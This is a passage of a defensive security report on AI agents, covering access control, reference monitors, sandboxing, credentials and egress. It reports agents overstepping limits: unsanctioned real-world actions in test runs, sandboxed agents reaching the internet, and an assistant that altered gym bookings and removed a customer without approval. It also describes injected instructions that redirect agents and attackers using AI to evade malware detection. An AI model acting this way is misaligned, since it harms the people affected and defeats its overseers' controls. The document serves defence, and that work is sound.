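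| Operation | Weaknesses it used | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Stolen administrator and remote-access credentials; users deceived into granting access to their email | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Keys and tokens left in published apps and code | Data from about 200 customers taken through one software provider |
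| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Weak or stolen passwords; exposed management consoles | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Test sandbox that held live AI keys | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Exposed AI keys; flaws in website software | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets |

Credentials appear in every row. Some attackers stole them from people, and others found them where a developer had left them. GTG-50020 also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model. All failed, although Anthropic does not say which controls stopped them.

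AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) shows more clearly what makes an attacker fail. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, tools and notes on a publicly accessible server, so they could read about failed attempts as well as successful ones. The attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, and used at least two commercial AI providers.

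Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls' owners had left the management log-in pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. Amazon saw no use of flaws in the firewalls' software. The attacker then took credentials for the networks behind the firewalls from their configuration files, and at several organisations went on to copy the central database of users' log-in details.

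Closing the management page to the internet would have blocked this route whichever model the attacker used. With a second log-in factor, a guessed password would not have been enough. Further inside the networks, the attacker's notes record repeated failures where the owners had patched their software or closed the necessary ports. At one confirmed victim, the attacker concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected". In AWS's account, the attacker usually responded to stronger defences by moving to an easier target. AWS does not attribute any of the failures to refusals by either provider's model.

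This is good evidence for basic security measures, but the attacker was weak. Amazon found that the group could not fix a failed attack or adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. The evidence also shows that a well-defended organisation can escape while the attacker breaks into another network.

More capable attackers can get past some of the same defences. In one month, one of GTG-10007's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network appliances. OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws in the Hugging Face intrusion. An organisation cannot patch a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. GTG-20006 had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it, which weakens any defence that relies on recognising known files.

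Defences that do not depend on recognising the attacker's tools may hold up better. In a post for SANS, Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and systems, because an agent cannot easily tell them from real ones. The agent wastes time on them, and staff get a reliable alert because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. The company with the support desk could add a few invented customers to its database and make sure no ticket refers to them. If any agent opened one of those records, the company would have good reason to investigate, even if the agent's model had never refused anything.

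## How access control limits what an agent can reach

Access control is the part of a system that decides which identity may perform which action on which resource, and enforces the decision. It can keep an agent from opening a record, whereas a decoy record alerts staff only after the agent has opened it.

Access control is different from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. When the support agent presents its credential, the database can confirm that the request comes from that agent. Deciding whether the agent may read a particular customer's record is a separate step, called authorisation. A company with strong authentication but loose authorisation can identify which agent copied its data, but it has not prevented the copying.

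An instruction in the system prompt, the harness's standing instructions to the model, is not access control, because the database would still return any record the model requested. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper published by the network company Cloudflare, concludes that a boundary does not count as one if you can talk your way past it. A model's promise to respect the limit adds little, because the promise is more text from the same model.

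### One tool call through a reference monitor

A reference monitor is the component that checks each requested action against a policy before it happens. For the support agent, the monitor could be code in the harness or a gateway in front of the database.

Suppose customer 4821 has an open ticket about a late delivery. The model writes a request to read that customer's record. The harness puts the request into a fixed form that lists the operation (read), the resource (record 4821) and the agent's current ticket. Silverlock's design requires the system to carry out exactly the request it checked, because a check does not protect anything if the request can change afterwards.

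The monitor then checks who made the request. The credential shows that it was the support agent, working on this ticket for the support team. The policy allows the support agent to read a customer's record while it is handling an open ticket from that customer. Record 4821 meets this condition, so the monitor allows the read and the database returns the record. If the model had requested record 4822, or tried to delete record 4821, the monitor would have refused because the policy permits neither action. Refusing whatever the policy does not expressly permit is called default deny. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for agent security.

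Finally, the monitor logs the identity, the task, the operation, the record and the decision. Silverlock recommends that these entries come from the components that enforce the policy, since an attacker who can influence a model's actions can also influence its account of them. The log should also distinguish reading from changing, because an agent that has read ten thousand records leaves a different problem from one that has altered them. The monitor also logs the requests it refuses, so staff can see a misdirected agent trying to open records even if its model never detected anything wrong.

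### What has to be true for the check to work

A reference monitor enforces even a bad policy. A policy of least privilege gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and, to make this easy, can write to any file on company devices. An insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights than the program gets it to act for them.

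Complete mediation means that every route to an action passes through the check. If the support agent can also run a reporting tool, or read a backup file on its server, a check on the customer lookup tool protects very little. A check in the database covers more routes, but the database may receive a query without any indication of which ticket prompted it. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a semantic gap. People write policies about tasks and customers, but the system has to enforce them on files, queries and network connections.

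Christodorescu and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the gap. The first is for browser agents, which work by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks at certain points on the screen would be nearly useless, so a research system called ceLLMate checks the web requests that the clicks produce, which show what the agent is trying to do. The second, used by CaMeL and FIDES, is to have the agent write its plan as a program first, so that ordinary software can analyse it. This assumes that each tool has a clear meaning, such as "read one customer's record", because a tool that runs any command is much harder to analyse.

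The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. For the support agent, it includes the operating system, the reference monitor and the policy itself. Engineers try to keep it small because a mistake in any part can break the policy. They also have to protect it from the agent. An agent that can edit its own policy can grant itself any permission, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to run them where they cannot write to the logs.

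### Sandboxing

An agent that can run code can bypass checks in the harness, because the code may open a file or a network connection directly. A sandbox blocks many of these routes by isolating the agent from the host, the machine the agent runs on. Android phones apply the same idea to apps, so by default one app cannot read another app's files.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to run agents in a sandbox at all times, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC's scale for isolating an agent's computing ranges from no separation between the agent and other work to dedicated hardware. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

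The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox and recommends several layers of isolation. In the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the sandboxed agents reached the internet through a shared service meant only for fetching software packages.

A sandbox can also work as designed and still allow harm if its boundary is too wide. In the AI Security Institute's tests with internet access, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in the real world across ten of 122 runs. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) points out that they did not need to escape the sandbox to do so. Their access went beyond what the testers meant to authorise.

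### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026 and later revised, builds these ideas into a general argument. Its researchers, from Google, Nvidia, three US universities and elsewhere, object to the common approach of trying to make the model itself robust against every malicious input. Attackers repeatedly got past such defences in image-recognition systems, and they see the same pattern with language models. They propose treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, as useful but not trusted to enforce its own limits.

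The paper's threat model assumes an attacker with limited power, who controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, but has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken into the trusted computing base. The paper makes no assumption about how the model will respond, so the reference monitor has to block prohibited actions whether the model is well behaved, confused or misaligned. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, which therefore has to withstand hostile requests.

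Under this definition, an attempt that the monitor blocks is not a security violation, whatever the model intended. Good behaviour by the model still helps because it leaves fewer attempts for the other defences to block.

The authors examine eleven published attacks on commercial agents and mark which of five security principles each one violated. Counting the marks gives these totals:

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks that violated it |
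|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes through the check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 |

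Every attack violated at least two principles. Five of the eleven are not marked as violating least privilege, so narrower permissions alone might not have stopped them. All eleven are marked as violating the information flow principle, which concerns where data may go after an agent has read it. Any theft of data violates that principle almost by definition, so this result partly reflects the choice of attacks.

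The other counts are approximate too. For an attack on one agent's long-term memory, the paper's text lists excessive privilege among the causes, but its table does not. In another case, a coding agent asked for human approval before running many risky commands, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one that could send data out. The paper classes this as a failure of least privilege and information flow, though it also looks like incomplete mediation, because the command ran unchecked.

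The paper gives good reasons to think these principles would have prevented or limited the attacks, but its evidence comes from case studies, not trials of repaired products. It is also not independent of the work by Christodorescu and colleagues, because both analyse the same eleven attacks and share several researchers.

### One record instead of 100,000

The company with the support desk can give its agent a credential that opens all 100,000 customer records at any time. If it sets narrower permissions, the reference monitor lets the agent read only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling.

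| Event | All 100,000 records | One record per open ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a ticket and requests the wrong customer | The database returns the record, and a stranger's address may end up in a draft | The monitor refuses and logs the request |
| An injected instruction makes the model gather records | The model can collect records until something else stops it | The model can misuse one record |
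| The model misunderstands the right customer's complaint | The draft is wrong | The draft is equally wrong |
| An outsider's agent uses an employee's stolen password | The loss depends on the employee's permissions | The loss still depends on the employee's permissions |

The narrow setting greatly reduces how much data a mistake can expose, even though the model is no more reliable. As an invented example, suppose the model goes wrong on one ticket in 1,000 and, in the worst case, exposes every record it can reach. That averages 100 exposed records per ticket if it can reach 100,000 records, but only 0.001 if it can reach one. To match that lower figure with broad access, the company would need a model that went wrong on only one ticket in 100 million. Most real errors would expose far less than the whole database, but reducing access can still be easier than finding a sufficiently reliable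 model.

The company still has to establish whose ticket it is. If the system relies on an email address typed into the contact form, a stranger can enter a customer's address, and the monitor will apply the rule correctly but open the wrong person's record. The system therefore needs to identify the customer from something the sender cannot choose, such as a logged-in account. The software that does this becomes part of the trusted computing base.

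Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend applying the user's own permissions when the system retrieves data, before any reaches the model. If a person cannot open a record through the normal application, an agent working for them should not be able to either. At the support desk, this rule alone would be too loose, because employees may be entitled to look up any customer. Silverlock's design gives the agent only the access that the task, the person and the agent's own role all permit, so the ticket would narrow the employee's wide access.

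An agent can affect someone else's record with no attacker involved. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian incident in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. If the booking system had let each account change only its own entries, it would have rejected the removal. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, lists poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such actions more likely.

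### Tasks that change as they proceed

The support agent's rule is simple because one ticket usually involves one customer. Other tasks are harder to plan for. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text that strangers wrote, and some of that text might influence which permissions it requests.

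When an agent receives a new request, clearing its memory and working out permissions from that request is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. Keeping the memory is more useful but leaves the agent open to manipulation. The researchers consider this an open problem and suggest writing permissions in a language precise enough for software to calculate how each addition changes what the agent can do overall.

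Silverlock is stricter. Someone defines the permissions for a type of task in advance, and those permissions cannot grow while the task is running. If the agent needs more, a person or an authorised system must start a new task. If the support agent came across a ticket about a present that one customer sent to another, it would have to stop, and an employee would have to authorise a task covering both records. This is secure, but slow if such tickets are common.

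The company could use its logs to adjust the rule over time. In Silverlock's design, the system recommends removing permissions that agents never use and adding ones that legitimate work repeatedly fails without. A person reviews each recommendation, and any change applies only to future tasks. The review is necessary because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

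### Policies in ordinary language

Managers tend to write policies such as "only open records you need for the ticket". A person can interpret that sentence, but a reference monitor needs a condition it can evaluate, such as whether the customer number on the record matches the one on an open ticket.

The two versions will sometimes disagree. A parent might write about a child's account, which the agent needs to see although the numbers differ. A ticket might stay open by mistake for months after the problem is solved, so the monitor keeps allowing access that nobody needs. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a perfect translation would require the sentence and the formal rule to give the same result in every situation the system could reach. No one can fully check this, because the sentence is ambiguous. Many existing tools use a language model to translate and do not verify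 the result.

The paper proposes research on three partial solutions. Developers could define terms such as "sensitive" for each system, restrict how people write policies so that software can more reliably compare a policy with its formal translation, and estimate how far the translation might depart from the original. Until these methods work, an organisation can have a person review the formal rule before it takes effect. The monitor will then enforce the rule consistently, including any mistakes the reviewer missed.

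### A second model as the judge

A second model could read the policy, written in ordinary language, and judge each action against it. It could handle the parent's ticket without a special rule. But it could make mistakes, and an attacker could try to deceive it with the same text that deceived the first model.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare using a model to judge requests to a memory protection feature in a processor that works only some of the time. As with refusals, an attacker can search for failures even if they are rare, and engineers cannot prove in advance which requests the model will wrongly allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches the same conclusion about using a model as the reference monitor.

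The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nevertheless recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, alongside hard limits that agents cannot override. The two positions are compatible if the second agent can only refuse requests. For example, a hard limit might restrict the support agent to one record, while the second agent decides whether it has a good reason to open that record. A mistaken approval would then expose at most one record, and a mistaken refusal would delay an employee. If the second agent could also grant access to other records, its mistakes could expose the whole database.

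### People who approve without reading

A person can judge unusual cases better than a fixed rule can, but only if they read the request. Suppose the support agent handles 200 tickets a day and makes five tool calls on each. If an employee had to approve every call, they would get a prompt about every 29 seconds in an eight-hour day. Silverlock warns that constant approvals lead to fatigue and reflexive clicking. If the company required approval only when the agent requested a second customer's record, and 2% of tickets needed one, the employee would get four prompts a day.

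The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise reserving human approval for actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Like Microsoft, they say the agent should not decide which actions need approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

Even with fewer prompts, a user may misunderstand what approving one would allow, and an agent under an attacker's influence may describe its request misleadingly. The prompt should therefore show the exact action the monitor is holding and the record it involves, as well as any explanation the model has written. Approval also works poorly as the only safeguard. An employee who wrongly approves a policy change could expose every customer, whereas wrongly approving a second record exposes only one more.

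### Mandatory access control

In many systems, a file's owner can decide who else may use it. Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets the limits, and neither users nor programs can relax them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in a design called SEAgent.

SEAgent uses a strict definition of least privilege, in which any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil a user's request is a privilege escalation. Usually nobody knows that set in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with labels. Developers label each agent, tool and database with its security attributes. As the agents work, SEAgent records how information moves between them and compares each path with the policy. It then blocks the next action, allows it or asks the user.

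The researchers first tested existing defences in a simulated smart home. A guest could still get the agent to open the front door, even though developers had fine-tuned its model to resist injected instructions. They then tested SEAgent on two standard collections of attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier design called IsolateGPT, which separates tools from each other but uses a language model to plan the work, completed up to 34% fewer.

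These results suggest that strict rules need not make an agent much less useful. But the design assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to. No attacker prompted the assistant that changed the gym bookings, or the Claude models in Anthropic's evaluations. A fixed rule could still block such an action if the labels happened to cover it, but the tests do not measure how often they would. Someone also has to choose the labels, and if the company labels its whole customer database as ordinary internal data, SEAgent will protect it only as ordinary internal data.

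### Official guidance on permissions

Government agencies largely agree on how to set an agent's permissions. The joint guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to give every agent its own identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse any not on it. It also recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task needs and having a central service decide on every request as it arrives. The NCSC published similar advice that month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told organisations to grant access for the shortest time required and not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain.

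Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued more detailed interim advice on 20 August, pending formal guidance, after several incidents over the summer. The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much independence an agent needs before choosing its controls, and to write down what the agent must never do. It also advises them not to rely on prompts alone and to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean stopping its software and cutting off its access to both the network and the model.

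In the United States, NIST has been working on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. From February to April, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, sought public comment on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) asked for views on authorisation, auditing and ways to limit prompt injection. The work continued in the autumn with a series of posts on agent identity, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

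The most demanding US advice is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" where most guidance uses "AI". This voluntary advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them. The agencies recommend clear instructions about a task's scope as well as technical limits on access.

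They also advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to test the controls before relying on them. Before its agent handles a real ticket, the company with the support desk could have an engineer open a test ticket for one customer, request another customer's record through every tool the agent has, and confirm that the monitor blocks each request.

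## How credentials are scoped, shortened and kept out of reach

A reference monitor applies its policy to whoever presents a valid credential. If someone copies the support agent's database key to another machine, the database may answer that machine as if it were the agent. NIST's glossary entry *credential* lists several official definitions, one of which describes an object that binds an identity to something its owner possesses and controls. Many keys that programs use lack this binding and work for anyone who has a copy.

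People who call a credential secure may mean any of five things.

| Property | Question | Poor choice for the support agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does it open? | All 100,000 customer records | The record for the open ticket |
| Lifetime | How long does it work? | One year | 15 minutes |
| Secrecy | Who can read it? | Any program on the agent's server, including the agent | Only a separate program that contacts the database |
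| Attribution | Whose action does the log show? | "Support team" | This agent, on this ticket, for this employee |
| Revocability | How fast can staff cancel it, and what else stops working? | Nobody knows which programs depend on it | Staff can cancel it at once without affecting other agents |

Improving one property of a credential may not improve the others. A key that only one program can read may still give access to the whole database. A token that expires after 15 minutes may be impossible to cancel before then, because some systems check only its signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. Attribution is also limited, because the log shows the agent's name even when a thief uses the agent's credential.

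### Counting exposure in record-hours

A credential's exposure is roughly the number of records it opens multiplied by the hours it stays valid. In a hypothetical database of 100,000 records, a key that opens every record for a year has an exposure of 100,000 × 8,760, or 876 million record-hours. A token that opens one record for 15 minutes has an exposure of 0.25 record-hours.

| Lifetime | All 100,000 records | One record |
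|---|---|---|
| One year | 876,000,000 record-hours | 8,760 record-hours |
| 15 minutes | 25,000 record-hours | 0.25 record-hours |

Comparing a single token with the key understates the tokens' total exposure, because the company needs a new token for every ticket. At 200 tickets a day, it would issue 73,000 tokens a year, which together expose 18,250 record-hours. That is still 48,000 times less than the key exposes.

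The measure gives every record equal weight, although one with bank details matters more than one with a delivery address. It also leaves out how fast data can be copied. At 200 records a second, a program could copy the whole database in under nine minutes. A thief with a fresh 15-minute token for all the records could take everything, even though that token scores about 35,000 times lower than the year-long key. A short lifetime helps most when someone finds a credential late, in an old log or a backup, but scope matters more against a thief who uses it immediately.

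Record-hours also leave out how likely anyone is to obtain the credential, and whether it lets them change records as well as read them.

### A separate identity for each agent

Developers often give an agent a service account (an account for software rather than a person) with a fixed password or key. Cloudflare calls this one of the biggest mistakes it sees, because the approach soon proves inadequate when an organisation needs fine-grained permissions and audit logs.

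Staff first register the support agent with a named owner and a purpose. They then create an identity that no other agent uses and attach the agent's permissions to it. Each system the agent contacts logs that identity. When the company retires the agent, staff delete the identity, which also removes the permissions.

Existing standards cover much of what is needed to manage agents' identities. The NCCoE is considering SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which automates creating and removing identities across many systems. It wants access systems to tell agents from people and to link each agent to the user it acts for. It has asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the NCCoE's paper. In a post based on those comments,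 NIST observes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. The project is still at an early stage, and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists it as soliciting comments.

A separate identity restricts nothing by itself. It gives the company something to attach narrow permissions to, and something to cancel.

### A new token for each ticket

Silverlock adds an issuing service that creates a credential for each task. At the support desk, it would work like this:

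1. A ticket arrives, and the harness proves its own identity to the issuing service and names the ticket.
2. The service works out what this agent may do on this ticket for this employee.
3. It issues a signed token that carries the agent's identity, the employee's, the task and an expiry time.
4. The harness presents the token with each request, and the database checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission.
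5. The token expires no later than the end of the task.

Silverlock also binds the token to a second key that stays in the harness. Every request must include a proof made with that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. DPoP, the existing standard for such proofs, covers a request's type and address but not its contents, so it does not replace the harness's own check on the request. An attacker who takes over the harness has both the token and the key.

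Attribution gets harder when one agent calls another, because the last system in the chain may receive only the last agent's identity. Tokens can carry a nested list of everyone who acted earlier. *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes a short-lived signed token that preserves the original user's identity through a chain of services and that those services cannot alter without authorisation.

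IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* recommends that developers consider short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens bound to the program that uses them. It describes binding combined with real-time cancellation as the most secure practice, but warns that some organisations' security systems may not be mature enough for it.

### Secrets the agent can read

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of findings by the company's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them. The agents the team exploited typically shared four failures: unauthorized people could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, their outgoing connections were unrestricted, and they could read secrets stored in plain text.

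These failures made each other worse. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the internal network. The team could misuse those credentials through the agents, and could often collect them to use elsewhere.

Developers commonly pass secrets to a program through environment variables, which are settings held in memory, to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when the program runs only the developer's own code. But an agent that can run commands can also read those variables. In some tests, network limits stopped NVIDIA's team from sending secrets directly over the network, but the agent disclosed them in the chat.

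NVIDIA does not report how many agents it assessed or how often each failure occurred. Most of the agents were connected to chat, and the list covers only those that proved exploitable, so it cannot show how common the failures are among agents in general. NVIDIA also recommends its own sandbox as one of several options. The findings show that these weaknesses exist in working agents and that skilled testers can exploit them. The team found the most advanced models harder to manipulate but could still subvert nearly all of them given enough time and expertise.

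A credential proxy is a program that adds a credential to a request after the request leaves the agent. The support agent's model writes a request for record 4821 without a credential. The harness passes the request to the proxy, which runs where the agent cannot read its memory or files. The proxy checks that the destination and operation are permitted, then fetches the credential from a secrets manager, a store that releases secrets only to approved programs. It adds the credential and sends the request to the database. The agent receives only the customer's record, so the model has no credential to disclose.

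The proxy prevents the credential from being copied, but a redirected agent can still misuse it by requesting anything the proxy permits. An intruder on the agent's server can do the same if the proxy accepts requests from every program there. The credential therefore still needs a narrow scope.

Simpler arrangements remain common. In its product documentation, Cloudflare tells users to store an agent's secret in a secure location "that your agent can read". This takes minutes to set up but creates the exposure NVIDIA warns against.

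### Rotation and scanning

Rotation means replacing a secret, such as a key, with a new one. Staff create the new key, give it to every program that needs it, confirm that the programs work and then cancel the old key. Cancelling the old key provides the protection, since otherwise the company has two working keys. If the company rotates a key every 30 days, a thief who steals it on a random day can use it for 15 more days on average. Rotation does not narrow what the key opens, and a thief who can still get into the company's key store can take the replacement too.

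Scanning looks for secrets left where they should not be. Software searches code, files and messages for text that looks like a key, tests whether the key still works where possible, and alerts someone who can cancel it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.6 million new secrets in public code changes on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and it acknowledges that many secrets that still work give access to little of value.

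AI tools add to the problem. GitGuardian (2026) found that about 3.2% of code changes made with the help of Claude Code leaked a secret, roughly twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. It cautions that this may reflect mistakes by inexperienced developers, some of whom ignore the AI's warnings. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The documentation for such connections often recommends putting credentials in those files.

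About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian studied came from collaboration and productivity tools instead of code. GitGuardian also lists ticketing systems among the places where secrets leak. If an employee pastes a password into a support ticket, the support desk's agent will read it.

A leaked secret can keep working long after it is detected. Of the valid secrets that GitGuardian detected in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. GitGuardian explains that teams avoid replacing keys because they fear breaking the systems that use them. Verizon's 2025 breach report gives a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked on GitHub, according to ASIS International. Either delay is long enough for an attacker to find and use the key, whereas a 15-minute token would have expired long before the delay ended.

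### Multi-factor login for people

An outsider with only an employee's password can bypass every limit on the support agent unless the company uses multi-factor login, which also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone or a physical security key. After supplying both, the employee receives a session token that keeps the browser logged in. A thief who steals that token needs neither the password nor the second proof.

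Recent figures on stolen credentials depend heavily on what the researchers count. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches, found that attackers first got in by misusing credentials in 13% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier, and through software flaws in 31%. Descope, a company that sells login software, points out that part of the fall comes from a new category in Verizon's method, and that the old method would have given 16%. When Verizon counted credential abuse at any stage of the attack, the share was 39%.

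The security company Mandiant found a similar pattern in how attackers got in. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) attributes 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 to software flaws, and SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials accounted for 9%. Palo Alto Networks (2026) says in its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations, but that category is much broader than stolen passwords. All these figures cover only attacks up to late 2025 that organisations discovered and investigated, and TechTarget notes that Verizon's data predate Anthropic's Mythos models.

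An intruder is more likely to get in through a software flaw than with a stolen credential, but often uses credentials later. For example, an outsider's agent that enters the support company through an unpatched server still needs a way into the customer database, such as a credential.

Kutscher reports that attackers often get past multi-factor login by deceiving staff over the telephone, and that they collect long-lived tokens and session cookies. They also steal keys from software suppliers and use them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. Many accounts lack a second factor. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor login on their cloud accounts.

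Two-factor login with one-time codes from a phone does not transfer easily to agents. If the company stores the code generator on the agent's server beside the password, a thief who breaks into the server gets both. Binding a token to a key in the harness gives similar protection without a phone.

### Valid credentials that still cause harm

An employee may let an agent work in a browser where the employee has already logged in and passed the second-factor check. The agent can then do everything the employee can, the log shows only the employee's name, and cancelling the session locks both of them out. A delegated token that names both the agent and the employee, and carries fewer permissions than the employee has, fixes all three problems. If an older application offers only a full login, the company could create a second account with fewer rights or send the agent's requests through a proxy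 that permits only certain operations.

Sharing one credential among several agents causes problems that a shorter expiry time does not fix. If five agents use the same key, it has to open everything that any of them needs, and staff cannot tell from the log which one made a request. If one agent misbehaves, cancelling the key also stops the other four, so staff may hesitate to do it.

Separate identities solve that problem, but they do not help when one agent serves several people. Silverlock describes an agent shared by Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If the agent reads a source under Alice's authority and then draws on it to answer Bob, it leaks data to him even though every credential worked as designed. Restricting the agent to what both may see makes it less useful. Keeping each item's permissions attached as it moves through the agent's context might help, but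 Silverlock knows of no widely used system that does this from end to end.

An agent can also use a valid token for the wrong purpose. In another of Silverlock's examples, an agent compares a payment company's report with its own firm's ledgers. An attacker has hidden an instruction in a ledger entry to attach the full account history to a support case at the payment company. The agent starts the task with permission to contact support, but the design blocks the attack by withdrawing that permission before the model sees any protected data.

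A narrow token limits how much data an agent can leak, but preventing the leak also requires a rule about where the data can go. For example, a support agent's 15-minute token might open only one customer's record, but an injected instruction could still make the agent put that customer's address in a reply to someone else.

The last case is a secret that is already public. If an outsider's agent finds the company's database key in published code and its model declines to use it, the key still works for the next person who finds it. The tokens stolen in the Nx attack likewise still worked after models refused to help. Deleting the code is not enough, because others may have copied the key. Staff have to cancel the key, issue a replacement and search the logs for any use of the old key since it became public.

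### Delays, broken tasks and a new target

Requesting a token for every ticket adds little delay. If each request took a tenth of a second, 200 tickets a day would add 20 seconds. Tokens that expire in the middle of a task cause more trouble. If the agent has to wait an hour for an employee to answer a question, its token will have expired when it resumes. In Silverlock's design the harness can renew the token, but only up to the task's maximum duration. A task that runs past that limit may stop halfway, for example after recording a refund in one system but before updating another. Developers who see many such failures will be tempted to issue longer-lived tokens.

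Every agent also depends on the issuing service. If it goes down, the support agent can't start new tickets, and its existing tokens expire within 15 minutes. Silverlock requires the shared control systems to refuse requests they cannot check, which protects the data but stops work. The company would need employees ready to answer tickets by hand.

An attacker has good reason to target whatever can obtain new tokens. Token Security, which sells products in this field, points out that a 15-minute lifetime gives little protection if an intruder can keep requesting replacements. The NHI Management Group also regards token issuance as the point to control, because limiting a token's lifetime is not enough by itself.

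The support company can limit the damage by having the issuing service check each request against the ticket system. An intruder who controlled the harness for a day could then get tokens for about 200 customers, and would need around 500 days to reach all 100,000. This works only if the intruder cannot create tickets in other customers' names.

An intruder who took over the issuing service, or stole the key that signs its tokens, could open every record. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid for US government agencies and cloud providers, addresses this kind of risk. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, the draft warns of continuing weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens. The company should therefore run the issuing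 service on a separate machine that agents can reach only to request a token. Its administrators should use multi-factor login and practise replacing the signing key before they have to do it during an attack.

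## How outgoing traffic is limited and watched

To limit where an agent sends the data it has read, a company has to control egress, the traffic that leaves its systems. Narrow permissions and short-lived tokens do not do this. Egress filtering blocks connections to unapproved destinations. Proxying routes outgoing traffic through a checkpoint. Exfiltration monitoring looks for suspicious transfers, and information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

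| Control | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Egress filtering | The destination of each connection | What the connection carries, and who receives it at a permitted service |
| Proxying | The destination and, if the proxy can decrypt the traffic, the request itself | Data hidden in a request that looks normal |
| Exfiltration monitoring | Volumes, times, destinations and recognisable patterns | Small or slow leaks, and leaks to places the agent often contacts |
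| Information-flow control | The origin of the data in each message | Which of several sources a model actually used |

### Blocking destinations

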